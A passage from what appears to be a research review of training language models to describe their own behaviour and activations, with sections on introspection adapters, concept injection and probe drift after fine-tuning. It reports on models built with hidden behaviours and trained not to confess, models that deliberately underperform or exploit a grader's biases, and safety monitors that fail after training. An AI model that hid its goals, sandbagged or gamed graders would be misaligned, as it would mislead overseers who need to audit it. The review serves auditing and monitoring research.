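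In a harder version, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain its answers to hint questions while also teaching it answers to nonsense questions, such as which label an invented catalogue assigns to an invented crystal. The training data included no explanations for the nonsense questions, yet the model explained its behaviour on them with 90.5% accuracy. On nonsense questions that were not in the training data, its accuracy was 79.8%. It usually followed the hint on these new questions, so it could easily predict that its answer would change without the hint, but it also had to name which of four options it would choose instead. A model trained without the nonsense data could explain this behaviour only at chance level.

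They found similar tracking when they trained the model on four mixtures of explanations and more realistic data. The model described its shifted behaviour better than its original behaviour. It also described the shifted behaviour better than a model trained only on explanations did. The model mostly kept its general ability, although the mixture of refusal explanations and web text lowered scores by about 5 percentage points on a set of school maths problems and 7 on a test of truthfulness.

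In these mixtures, explanation training continued while behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour after training the model to predict itself, and too much of the later training destroyed that ability. Developers therefore have better evidence for including self-description in every round of training than for teaching it only once.

### One adapter for many altered models

Another approach is to include changes to the model in the training data. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of one model, usually Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to have known behaviours. One version introduces mistakes when asked to fix spelling, one plays down fire risks, and one answers maths questions correctly only when given a password. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that works with all of them.

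Training changes only the adapter A in the combined model M + Δᵢ + A, where M is the original model and Δᵢ is the change that produces version i. The combined model's loss is −log p(y | x), where x is a general question about unusual behaviour and y describes the behaviour taught to version i. The same question has a different correct answer for each version, so the adapter can't succeed by memorising one description and has to use the effects of Δᵢ. A second stage of training favours accurate reports over invented ones.

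Each version stays fixed while the adapter learns, as in the frozen-copy design. But there are hundreds of targets instead of one, and the aim is to describe targets that didn't exist during training.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as favouring one country's geopolitical interests. The models' creators had also trained them not to confess. An investigating AI agent questions each model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter itself produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

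The reports are more useful as leads than as findings. When the team applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of responses mentioned behaviour of this kind, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that don't do this. In another test, a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader reported 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported the goal behind them, which was to score well with that grader.

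The adapter also describes changes better than it describes behaviours that were there from the start. For two behaviours introduced after an adapter's training, its reports were correct 22% and 26% of the time. When the same behaviours were present in the base model throughout training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Bersia and Gaintseva's activation oracles had a similar weakness: they failed to name a secret word that was present throughout their training. An adapter trained on differences can therefore miss problems shared by every version.

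Most fine-tuning isn't meant to implant a behaviour that an investigator can later check. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from the public repository Hugging Face, many of them built for purposes unrelated to safety. They gave each model and its base model 1,523 safety test prompts in 13 categories, such as violence and cyberattacks. Another language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. The label was the difference between the two models' average ratings. To match it, a customer-support model that had become more willing to write phishing emails would have to report being riskier in the cyber category.

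Adapters trained on these labels generalised to new models and new safety categories. Yoshida and colleagues also designed an adapter that reads the base model's output W₀x and the fine-tuning's contribution Δh as separate inputs at each layer. A standard introspection adapter reads only the layer's input x. The new adapter generally performed better.

This design makes the result less of a self-description. While the model writes its report, Δh no longer acts on the layer directly and affects the output only through the adapter's own matrices. The adapter therefore interprets the fine-tuning more than it enables the fine-tuned model to describe itself. This doesn't matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a downloaded model is safe.

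How much the adapters learn from each particular model is less clear. Yoshida and colleagues patched activations and found that the base model's late-layer weights mainly drove the final verdict of "safer" or "riskier". If fine-tuning tends to weaken the same safeguards in most models, an adapter could get many verdicts right by relying on that general pattern. The new adapter did rely more on the differences caused by fine-tuning, which fits its better performance.

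### When the description changes the model

So far, a model's self-description has had to follow its behaviour to be accurate. Li wants the link to be causal in both directions, so that changing the self-description also changes the behaviour. The July 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests something close to this with a method called counterfactual reflection training.

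The researchers took 10,000 tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly completed, stopped each at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the training answers, they gave the same model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its models should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They removed the principles before training and computed the loss only on the written reflection, so the model never trained on examples of the honest behaviour itself.

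They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it had to summarise a coding task in which an agent had failed to find a bug and created one to report. In the other, it played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim. Lower scores mean more honesty:

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics-related directions removed |
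|---|---|---|---|
| Invented software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden deceptive instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The last column comes from an intervention on activations that used the Jacobian lens, a method that gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Moving an activation along a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later. After reflection training, the directions for words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active even when nobody asked the model to reflect. Removing these directions undid most of the improvement on the first test and about half on the second.

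The first result is convincing because removing the same directions left the original model's score at 0.25. On the second test, removing them also made the original model less honest, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the trained model's rise from 0.05 to 0.23 may therefore be a general effect of removing ethical concepts rather than a reversal of the training.

So training a model on what it would say if asked changed both its activations and its behaviour when it wasn't asked. The reflections mostly stated what the model *should* do rather than what it was about to do, so this result is only indirect evidence about self-prediction. We also can't tell from the comparison how much the counterfactual question matters, because training on similar passages about honesty in another format might have helped too.

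In Guo and colleagues' experiment with Llama's labels, Qwen learned to give explanations that described Llama's behaviour without behaving more like Llama itself. Qwen's answers agreed with Llama's about 55% of the time, whatever share of the labels came from Llama. The penalty on changed answers probably explains much of this, since it kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original while allowing its explanations to change. The reflection training, by contrast, had no such penalty and was meant to change behaviour. A developer who wants accurate reports without changing the behaviour they describe would need a similar penalty.

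## Language models trained to report states planted by the experimenter

The models in those experiments described their behaviour, not their activations. To train a model to report an activation, researchers need to know what the activation contains, and one way to know is to put it there themselves. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced a test of this kind in late 2025 and calls the method concept injection (Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

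The experimenter first needs a vector for a concept such as "bread". A common recipe is to run the model on "Tell me about bread", take the activation at the last token, and subtract the average activation for the same request about other words. While the model reads a question, the experimenter adds this vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the model's own activation, v the concept vector and α the strength. The question explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model notices one and what it is about.

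The experimenter decides whether to add the vector v, so the correct answer to "did you detect an injection?" stays the same however much training changes the weights. This label is as stable as one from a frozen copy, but the model reads its own current activations instead of another model's. The answer "bread" can become wrong if training changes how the model encodes bread after the experimenter extracts v, because v may then no longer represent bread. Extracting v again would fix this and needs only a forward pass for each prompt.

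### What untrained models report

Lindsey found that, at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. For example, Opus 4.1 received a vector extracted from text in capital letters and reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own output.

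A vector for "love" makes the word "love" more likely, so a steered model that is asked what it is thinking about may say "love" without having registered anything unusual. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an injected thought, because answering that takes more than saying the favoured word. In small models, however, injection can also make "yes" more likely. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected vectors into Llama-3.1-8B and asked it either about injected thoughts or about plain falsehoods, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift towards "yes" was practically the same for both kinds of question (r = 0.999). A general bias towards "yes" would produce equal shifts, although an appendix to the paper draws the opposite conclusion from the same correlation. Lindsey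 had asked Claude similar control questions and found no such bias.

Larger open models don't always reproduce the Claude result either. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no injection strength at which that model would name the concept immediately and still write coherent text. When the injection was strong enough for the model to name the concept reliably, the rest of its text was nonsense.

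Low scores may partly reflect refusals to answer. The forum post *Training models to detect activation steering* reports that an untrained DeepSeek-7B usually refused to engage with the question. Removing the directions that cause refusals can raise a model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false positives also rise from 0% to 7.3%.

### Training a model to notice the vector

That post described fine-tuning DeepSeek-7B to detect injections, and the work later grew to cover seven models. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained a LoRA adapter for each model on 500 concepts, adding the concept's vector about two-thirds of the way up the network. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector, and another quarter contained one while the prompt suggested a different concept. The rest were split evenly between random noise vectors and no injection. The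 team mixed in an equal amount of ordinary instruction-following data to preserve the models' other abilities.

They then tested the models on 121 concepts that had not appeared in training:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
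| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model reported an injection on the clean trials in this test. In a separate test of different token positions, Gemma gave false reports 4–6% of the time. When the team trained and tested Gemma with injections only a quarter of the way up the network, it reported an injection on every clean trial.

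A simple signal detection model explains why stronger pushes are easier to detect. If ordinary activations are normally distributed with covariance Σ, the best possible detector of a push of strength α along v has a signal-to-noise ratio of α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). In one dimension, this is the size of the push divided by the standard deviation of the activations. If that standard deviation is 2, a push of 1 gives a ratio of 0.5 and is easily lost in the ordinary variation, while a push of 8 gives a ratio of 4 and is easy to detect. Gemma's detection rate was near zero for α below 1 and above 90% at α = 2.

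The trained detector responds to particular directions, not to every change in the activations. Gemma correctly rejected 94% of noise vectors that were the same length as the concept vectors. The training data included such noise vectors, so this mostly shows that Gemma learned what it was taught. Gemma also learned to deny real changes to its activations when those changes carried no concept.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also extracted vectors for the same concepts by other methods. Gemma detected 64–96% of vectors whose cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those below 0.3. This suggests that if later training turned the model's own direction for bread far enough from the old vector, a detector fitted to old vectors would probably miss it. No method gave a similarity between 0.3 and 0.7, so we don't know where in that range detection would fail.

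### What the training changed inside the model

The team traced each vector's effect by subtracting Gemma's clean activations from its steered ones at each layer. At layer 28, where they added the vectors, the effects of different concepts pointed in different directions. By the last layer, these effects had largely turned towards one shared direction, and their average cosine with it had risen from about 0.2 to about 0.75 for 18 held-out concepts.

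This change in the vector's direction seems to cause the report. A linear map plus a constant, fitted to other concepts, predicts what the vector becomes by the last layer. Adding this predicted vector at the last layer gave the same probability of a report as a full steered run (0.50). Adding the original vector there gave only 0.33, about the same as noise.

Before fine-tuning, the model already transformed vectors in a similarly predictable way, but adding that earlier model's version of the predicted vector to the fine-tuned model did not trigger a report. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing computation instead of building a new one. They tracked only the planted vector, so their measurements don't show how far activations on ordinary text moved.

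A much smaller change to the model can also improve its reports of planted concepts. Training a single bias vector, which is added to the activation whatever the input, has raised detection of held-out concepts by 75 points and correct identification by 55, without increasing false positives. At the layer where it is added, a bias b shifts every score of a linear probe with weights w by the same amount, w·b, so changing the probe's threshold would correct for it. In later layers, the bias's effects would vary more between inputs.

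The adapters had much larger side effects. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Scaling the adapter to 0.7 of full strength raised the maths score to 66.5% but lowered detection from 95% to 77%. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

Training also weakened safety behaviour. With no vector injected, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before training and 23% after. Noticing a vector didn't help a model resist it either. When the team injected vectors that pushed models towards a wrong answer to a factual question, all five models tested gave that answer more often after detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of the increase happened because strong vectors often reduced the untrained models to gibberish, which doesn't count as the wrong answer,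 whereas the trained models stayed fluent.

### Which sentence, and how strongly

To avoid the bias towards "yes", Hahami and colleagues had models compare sentences instead. They showed a model ten numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. A tendency to agree doesn't help with this task, and random guessing is right 10% of the time. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on it, using the loss −log p(i | prompt), where i is the number of the altered sentence.

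On 50 held-out concepts, averaged over many layers and strengths, the 1B model improved from 9.6% to 60.6%, the 3B model from 14.4% to 34.7%, and the 8B model from 16.8% to 28.3%. Before training, the two larger models already reached 100% at their best setting, so they could locate a vector under the right conditions. The 1B model's result at its best setting rose from 15.4% to 100%, which is stronger evidence of a new ability.

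The task has no equivalent of a false positive. The prompt states that one sentence contains an injected thought, and during training the model always begins its answer by claiming to detect it. A model trained this way would presumably name a sentence even if nobody had injected anything.

The evidence for transfer to an untrained task is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The models also had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, which they had never practised. The 1B model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which Hahami and colleagues present as generalisation, but guessing scores 50%. A model that ignored the injections would also score 50%, because each pair appears twice with the strengths swapped. The untrained model scored well below that because it tended to pick the weaker injection, and reversing its answers would have scored about 70%.

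Training did transfer in some settings, with the trained 1B model reaching 100% at its best combination of layer and strengths, compared with 49.9% before training. Its overall average was 52.2%, so it must have scored below chance at other combinations. It seems to have become sensitive to strength without learning a consistent rule for which sentence was stronger.

Other abilities declined less than in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiments. When the injection layer varied during training, the 1B model's MMLU score fell from 49.1% to 46.7% and the 8B model's from 69.6% to 67.7%. Scores on Winogrande, a test of commonsense pronoun resolution, changed little. When the layer stayed fixed, the 8B model's MMLU score fell by nearly eight points.

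### When the text gives the answer away

In the sentence task, the text stays the same while the location of the injection changes, so a model can't find the right answer from the text alone. It might be able to with naturally occurring states, because the text that produces a state may also reveal what that state is.

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested models on natural states without changing any weights. According to Singh and colleagues, the experimenters ran a model on short accounts of everyday actions, some of them unethical, and recorded its activation h for each. They chose a direction w in activation space and gave each account one of two labels, depending on whether ⟨h, w⟩ was high or low. Then they showed the model a list of labeled accounts and asked it to label a new one.

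The direction comes either from a probe for ethical violations or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Since the weights don't change, training can't move the target. The labels describe an earlier run, so the model isn't reporting the state it is in while it answers. Models predicted the labels well above chance, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence that the models can monitor their own activations.

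Singh and colleagues tested whether the text alone was enough to predict the labels. They averaged the input embeddings of each account's words and fitted a linear classifier to the labels from principal component analysis. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the in-context predictions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the labels that come from a probe, they shuffled the ethical judgements before fitting the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, but one unrelated to ethics. The model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

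The classifier shows only that the model could have relied on the text. The shuffled labels are also a hard test, because even a reader with full access to a 4,096-number activation would struggle to identify an arbitrary direction from a limited number of examples. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the experiment might succeed. But a model could produce the original result without reading its activations, and they found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly their internal states favoured a false claim in the prompt over a fact they had learned. Gemma-3-27B chose the correct level out of three 42% of the time. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

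Anyone training a model on its natural states can run the same check by fitting a text-only classifier to the training labels. The check is needed because, in Li and colleagues' patching experiment, Qwen3-8B scored only about four points lower without the inserted vector.

### Noticing tampering, or noticing that something is odd

Concept injection passes this check by design, but Singh and colleagues raise a separate objection. In Lindsey's test, something unusual happens only in the trials with an injection, so a model that detects unusual events of any kind would give the same answers as one that detects changes to its activations.

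To separate the two, the researchers added trials with a strange prompt and no injection, such as one telling the model that it is obsessed with sushi. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B performed well on the original test, with few false positives, but they often classified the strange prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance, still favouring "injection", and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely passed the original test and failed the new one.

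They left out fine-tuned models, arguing that training may install a mechanism for the task rather than reveal a general capacity. They expect that models could be trained to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results partly support this. Trained Gemma still identified the injected concept 89% of the time when the prompt named the wrong concept, and 70% of the time when earlier text primed a different one. But every one of those trials contained an injection, so they did not test how the model responds to a strange prompt without one.

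Singh and colleagues also suggest three criteria for stronger evidence that a model represents its own processing. The signal should generalise to other disturbances of the relevant kind, the rest of the model should use it, for example to hedge or correct an answer, and it should be separable from any simple cue that triggers it. The trained detectors do poorly on the first two, since they missed vectors that pointed away from the training directions, and detecting a vector didn't help models resist its influence.

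Some models can report which concept the experimenter injected, which is the best reply to the objection that they only notice something odd. In a 32-billion-parameter open model, the answers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts researchers had injected earlier in the conversation, about half the maximum. Answers to control questions unrelated to introspection shifted less than answers to the introspective question. In one of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models copied out a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over the same words, so they didn't simply confuse the injection with the text. However, other large open models have detected injections but guessed the concept badly, and their most common wrong answer was "apple" whatever the vector was.

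The most recent replication, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), supports the sceptics. Shiller reran existing versions of the test on a wide range of models, examined how their trained habit of denying mental states affects the answers, and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. Only developers can directly examine the models that are the most plausible candidates for introspection, so Shiller says those developers should have to show that their models differ from the open ones.

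Much of this dispute is about what counts as introspection. Lindsey claims only a functional and unreliable ability, and doesn't directly demonstrate that models represent their own states as such. For monitoring, a report that "something is odd" could be useful whatever its source, as long as nobody takes it to describe a particular state.

### From planted states to natural ones

Experimenters can show that a report depends on an activation by planting a vector. If two runs share the same text and differ only in the vector, the vector must have caused any systematic difference between the reports. This comparison is rarely possible with natural states, because changing the state usually means changing the text.

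However, training on planted states may teach a model to ignore natural ones. Fonseca Rivera and Africa don't rescale their vectors, so at α = 1 the injected "bread" vector is about as large as the difference between the model's activations on a request about bread and on requests about other things. Gemma almost never reported weaker injections, and on clean prompts the correct answer was that there was no injection, whatever the prompt was about. A model that mastered the task would therefore report bread only when the text gave no reason for it. That is the right behaviour for detecting tampering, but a model describing its ordinary activations should also report bread when the text is about bread.

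The experiments also avoid the moving target, because the label concerns only αv and stays true even if the model's own activation h changes during training. Success therefore doesn't show that a model could keep describing h accurately as it changes. After training, Gemma lost most of its ability at school maths, and Qwen complied with harmful requests more often, even though the labels never depended on the weights. These side effects are more likely than the success to carry over to natural states, where training could also make the labels out of date.

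Planted vectors could still help test a model that is learning to describe its natural states. Every few thousand steps, developers could inject two vectors for the same concept at natural strength, one extracted before training and one extracted from the current model. If the descriptions respond more to the new vector, the model's encoding of the concept has changed and its descriptions have changed with it. If they respond more to the old vector, the model is still describing the encoding it started with.

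## Measurements of probes before and after further training

Engineers can compare old and new probes just as they can compare old and new concept vectors. They run the original probe on the trained model, then fit a second probe to that model's activations. Nearly all published measurements of this kind concern ordinary training. These measurements provide a baseline for judging self-prediction, because almost any change to the weights can damage a probe.

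### Drift and erasure

If the old probe fails and the new one works, the encoding has drifted. If the new probe fails too, training has either erased the property or made it undetectable with a linear probe.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Harmful requests produce (1, 1) or (1, −1), and harmless ones produce (−1, 1) or (−1, −1). The first number encodes whether the request is harmful, and the second encodes something unrelated, such as the request's language. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) reads only the first number, so it classifies every request correctly.

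Suppose training rotates every activation by 90 degrees, turning (x, y) into (−y, x). Harmful requests then produce (−1, 1) or (1, 1), and harmless ones (−1, −1) or (1, −1). The first number is now 1 for half of each class and −1 for the rest, so the old probe does no better than chance. A refitted probe with w = (0, 1) is always right again. If training had instead set the first number of every original activation to 0, both classes would produce (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no probe could separate them.

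Smaller rotations may do no harm at all. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the old probe gives harmful requests a score of 0.37 or 1.37 and harmless ones −0.37 or −1.37, so it still makes no mistakes. In this example, errors begin only at 45 degrees. (Rotations in real models can be larger: refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), while the classes stayed separable.)

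Training can also shift all the scores together. If it added 1.5 to the first number of every activation, a probe that flags scores above 0 would flag every request. AUROC, the usual measure in this field, wouldn't detect this failure. It would still be a perfect 1, because every harmful request would still score higher than every harmless one.

### How often fine-tuning breaks a probe

Duan fitted probes to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two small chat models, and tested them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other seven used LoRA adapters trained on general instructions, on refusing harmful requests, or on removing personal information from text. Duan tested each of these three adapters both as an add-on and merged into the weights, and trained one more refusal adapter on top of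 a quantized model. With four properties, six layers and five probes for each combination, this gave 2,520 comparisons:

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
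| LoRA adapter on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, so it leaves activations nearly unchanged, but fine-tuning has no such constraint. Merging the adapter made no difference, which suggests that the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how engineers serve the model.

The losses also depended heavily on what the probe was reading:

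| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Request is harmful | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Situation is high-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These figures include the quantized models, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Probes for personal information account for 360 of the 768 large drops, and quantization can explain at most 16 of those 360. Fine-tuning therefore caused a large drop in more than 80% of the comparisons for these probes.

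Duan suggests that a narrow property, such as the presence of a phone number, may lie along directions where activations vary little, so training easily shifts it. Some of the adapters were also trained on this kind of text. But training a behaviour doesn't always make the matching probe inaccurate, since the refusal probes stayed fairly accurate even after refusal training.

A small fall in AUROC can be serious for a monitor that must raise few false alarms. For high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases the probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. In a check of 12 comparisons, AUROC fell more for probes that read the model's response (0.082) than for those that read the prompt (0.030). A monitor that runs while the model is writing, like the one Alfano and colleagues fitted to Beam, may therefore degrade more than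 the main results suggest.

### Repairing a probe without labels

Most of this damage came from drift. Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 comparisons, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

An old probe can also work again without new labels. Duan ran the original and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map A that turns each updated activation h′ into an approximation of the original activation. The old probe then takes Ah′ as input instead of h′, and the same map works for every probe at that layer. In the two-number example, A would rotate every activation back by 90 degrees.

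Of 216 comparisons, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. Duan's standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the results were much better than the standard required. Probes for personal information returned to 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 before the updates. Shuffling the pairs of activations before fitting the map made the probes much worse.

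In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a rotation alone repaired only about half of the drift, so real drift is more complicated than a rotation. No map can restore information that training has erased, and a map fitted to ordinary prompts might fail for a property that those prompts rarely contain.

### Probes that survive distillation

Distillation fine-tunes a model on answers written by a stronger one. It is a much heavier intervention than training a small adapter, so one might expect it to do more damage. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found very little. Tsatsos fitted probes for unsafe requests to four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had distilled using 800,000 samples from its R1 reasoning model:

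| Base model | Old probe on base model | Old probe on distilled model | New probe on distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° |

The first three columns of figures are AUROC. A model's safety direction runs from its average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones, and the rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions. The developers' own chat versions of the four models gave similar results, with rotations of 17 to 34 degrees and changes in AUROC between −0.006 and +0.027.

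If the two classes formed round clouds of equal size and only the rotation mattered, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, or 82–86% at these angles. The old probes kept 88–98% on the distilled models. A probe's output changes only when activations move along its weight vector, so part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the output. This is based on four models, and Tsatsos treats it as exploratory. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to the safety direction.

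AUROC stayed stable despite some drift. The new probe beat the old one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. Unsafe requests had become slightly easier to detect in the later models, which roughly offset what the old probes lost through misalignment.

AUROC also failed to show a shift in the scores that caused more false alarms. Tsatsos tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate set that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of these requests on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones, although AUROC on this set changed by less than 0.05.

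### Why the two results differ

The two studies nearly agree on XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs unsafe requests with safe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", that contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained on it, and Duan's refusal probes, which also used it, had a median loss of only 0.005. Duan's largest losses came from probes for personal information, and Tsatsos had no such probe.

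The starting points also differ. Duan's refusal probes started at 0.993 on models already trained to chat, so further training could hardly improve that score. Tsatsos's probes started at about 0.9 on pretrained models, and later training could offset the drift by making unsafe requests easier to detect.

Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan's figures cover six fixed layers, some much more fragile than others. This probably explains little of the difference, because a simpler probe that Tsatsos tried at every layer never lost more than 0.030 on average. But losses on some topics can be much larger than the average. With a fixed layer, the old Llama probe lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events, compared with 0.019 on average.

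Duan read activations from a single token at the end of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model begins its answer, while Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of plain text. Fine-tuning on answers might change activations more at the position Duan used, but neither study tested this.

### Is the probe reading more than the words?

A probe might keep working after further training because it detects alarming words in the prompt, which training doesn't change. Tsatsos checked this by training classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which counted short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.878–0.931. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, compared with 0.669–0.840 for the probes on the base models, and the gap for Llama was only 0.03.

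The probes therefore detect something beyond the words, but how much depends on the test. They still work after further training, but this is weaker evidence that probes would keep working for properties the prompt doesn't reveal, such as whether a model intends to deceive. A model has to represent the words of a request after any kind of training, but the way it represents its own intentions may change.

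### When a new probe loses accuracy too

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found signs of both drift and erasure. Their prompts assign a task to each of several names, add distracting text, and then ask for the task that belongs to one name. A probe predicts the correct task from the model's activations. During reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With probes refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy still fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

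The other half could be erasure, or the model could have started to encode the answer in a way that a linear probe reads less well. The evidence for erasure is weak, because refitted probes showed no clear trend in another measurement during training on code. Training can also make a property easier to read. In OLMo-2-7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that probes for the digits carried in arithmetic changed little across the models it compared.

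A lower score may also mean that the model's beliefs have changed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that treat invented companies and people as real. A truth probe fitted to the original Qwen3-14B separated real things from fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84 before this training and 0.65 after it. But the trained model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The probe may have read the model's new beliefs correctly but lost accuracy because it was scored against the facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same kind of training lowered the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.82.

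### Maintaining a monitor

Engineers should test the old probe and a newly fitted one separately. If only the old probe fails, they can realign or refit it. If both fail, they need an earlier version of the model or a different kind of monitor. They should also recheck the threshold, even when AUROC hasn't changed.

Refitting requires separate labelled examples for fitting and testing the new probe. A label such as "this request is harmful" stays true when the model changes, but engineers have to collect labels such as "the model is lying here" again, as they do with self-description labels, because they describe one version of the model. Engineers can also do realignment later if they have saved the original model's activations on a set of unlabelled prompts.

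Duan recommends checking probes after every round of fine-tuning, with lighter spot checks after quantization. For teams that can't check every probe, Duan trained a predictor that ranks probes by their risk of failure before an update. When engineers could check only 30% of the probes, choosing them by this ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in performance than simpler methods did. During self-description training, a natural time to recalibrate probes is when developers regenerate the labels, since they are already running the current model.

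### The missing test after self-description training

No published study appears to have compared old and new probes after self-prediction or self-description training. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found better-calibrated confidence in a model's activations than in its stated forecasts. It leaves to future work whether training the model to state its internal confidence would sharpen or degrade the signal that probes read.

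Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, came close to testing this. They fitted a probe that uses a reasoning model's activations just before it answers to estimate the chance that the answer is right. They then replaced the confidence stated in the model's responses with the probe's estimate and fine-tuned the model on the edited responses. For Qwen3-14B, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.542 to 0.113.

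Their main method fine-tunes the pretrained base model, not the reasoning model whose activations the probe had read. One variant, which starts from the reasoning model, reduced the gap to 0.135. Running the old probe and a new one on that variant would show whether the signal changed when the model learned to report it.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) also used both a probe and an adapter. The probe distinguished an injected "pain" direction from "sadness" almost perfectly, and the adapter learned to report the injected state on every held-out task in the 7B and 8B models. But the two were separate checks on what the untrained model could have reported, so the results don't show how training the adapter affected the probe.

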